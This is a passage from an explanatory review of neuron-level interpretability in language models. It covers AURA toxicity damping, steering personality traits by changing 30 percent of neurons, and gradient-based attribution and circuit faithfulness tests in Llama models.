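The random control is stronger than in the earlier studies. Suau and colleagues damped five random sets of units in MPT 7B, which worsened perplexity but hardly changed toxicity. In the main text, they do not mention matching the sets by layer or activation, but the random units were not just inactive ones, since damping them worsened perplexity. Halving the activations of a well-chosen number of top-ranked units lowered toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by only 0.92, so the ranking picks out units that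 matter for toxic text.

The best results with damping in MPT 7B came from changing thousands of units, and AURA changes many more, so these results don't show that only a few units are responsible for toxicity. About half of all uninformative neurons have an AUC above 0.5 by chance, and AURA damps those too. Because its damping factor is gradual, these mistakes have little effect. With 2,500 comments, chance typically moves a neuron's AUC by about 0.014, which would reduce its activation by only 3 percent. In contrast, zeroing every unit with an AUC above 0.5 in MPT 7B pushed perplexity above 1,000, and so did damping them all by the best constant factor.

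The choice of comments also limited what AURA could suppress. In an instruction-tuned version of Falcon 7B, AURA halved toxicity on average when a prompt told the model to be toxic. It failed for some prompts that asked the model to be unethical and foolish, which the researchers attribute to a lack of comments covering those concepts.

### Changing 30 percent of the neurons

*Psychological Concept Neurons*, from April 2026, tests a much larger change on a modern architecture. Its concepts are the Big Five personality traits, and its sentences are the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, 12 per trait. The researchers put each statement into a prompt that asks the model to name the matching trait. They ranked hidden neurons by AP at the final token, then changed the top 30 percent for a trait. To boost a trait, they set its neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations on that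 trait's statements. To suppress it, they set the neurons to the 1st percentile of their activations on all other statements.

The first of two measurements of the effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct used a probe trained to predict the trait from the output of layer 16. Boosting the target trait and suppressing the correct one shifted the probe's prediction to the target in over 80 percent of trials for some traits, with little spillover (changes to a third trait). Suppression alone mostly caused spillover.

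The second measure was which trait the model itself would name. This time the researchers changed the top 30 percent of neurons across the whole model. The success rate was only about 50 percent for the best trait and much lower for others. Attempts to induce Agreeableness or Negative Emotionality often produced Extraversion instead. When they changed only neurons in layer 16, the success rate was close to zero.

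The shift in the probe's output is weaker evidence that the model uses the neurons than its size suggests. The changed neurons write directly into the vector that the probe reads, and the researchers had selected them for separating the same 60 statements. Pushing thousands of such neurons to extreme values should shift the output of a probe trained on the same distinction, whether or not later layers use that distinction. The generated labels are a better test of use, and the effect on them was modest. The study also reports no comparison with a random set of neurons.

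Thirty percent is about 4,300 neurons in one layer, or 138,000 in the whole model. As a share of the neurons examined, that is over 600 times what broke GPT-2 Large's text in the "bird" test. This test would not reveal broken text, because the model only had to choose among trait names at the first token.

It is hard to call so many neurons experts. The list is long because the rule selects 30 percent of the neurons, and with only 12 positive statements, some of the high scores will be due to chance. The five lists add up to 150 percent, so some neurons must be on more than one. The intervention is better described as pushing the model's overall state towards a trait. It suggests that information about the trait is spread over many neurons, but doesn't identify a small group that the model relies on.

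### Ranking neurons by their effect

A different approach is to rank neurons by their effect on the output from the start. Testing each one separately would require hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients, which show how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this with pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". The output measure $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. A simple estimate of neuron $i$'s contribution, called its attribution, is

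$$\text{Attr}_i \approx \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two sentences. If a neuron's activation is 10 on "parents" and 0 on "parent", but its gradient is 0.001, its attribution is 0.01. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.2 has an attribution of 0.4. The mean difference would rank the first neuron higher, and attribution the second.

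Gradients can be inaccurate when an activation changes a lot, because the gradient itself may change along the way. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. RelP, the method that worked best here, treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass.

The researchers then checked the rankings with mean ablation in the original Llama 3.1 8B. They kept a small set of neurons $C$, called a circuit, and replaced all others with their averages. The faithfulness of the circuit is

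$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron averaged. A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full preference for the correct verb. They also tested the reverse, averaging the circuit and keeping everything else. If the preference then disappears, the rest of the model cannot replace the circuit.

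About 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. This number counts a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Circuits built from the outputs of the feed-forward blocks had to be about 100 times larger than those built from hidden neurons, probably because the outputs mix the hidden neurons together.

The paper also compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder circuits were somewhat smaller with Integrated Gradients, but not with RelP. This weakens a common argument for training autoencoders, that single neurons are too entangled to give compact explanations. But the comparison covers only subject-verb agreement in short, similar sentences, and a small circuit can still be hard to understand. Some neurons in the circuits had clear descriptions, such as plural nouns in several languages, while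 others responded to a puzzling mixture of words.

A second experiment shows that a description of what activates a neuron may not predict the neuron's effect on the output. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the sixth group, described as responding to "state", did not change the top answer, even though the question depends on that concept.

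Scaling one neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. According to its description, this neuron responds to "is" in text about state capitals, but its output promotes the name of a capital. A search for neurons that respond to the names of capitals could have missed it, for the same reason that a word-level search could miss the "an" neuron.

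Attribution scores neurons by their effect on a particular answer, so it also picks out neurons that have nothing to do with the concept, such as ones that help the model produce any noun. Calculating both AP and attribution for "bird" would separate these from neurons that respond to the concept. If a neuron has high AP but almost no attribution over many prompts, it responds to birds but has little influence on the chosen output. High attribution with low AP probably means that the neuron does a more general job. Neurons that score high on both are the best ones to silence or force first.
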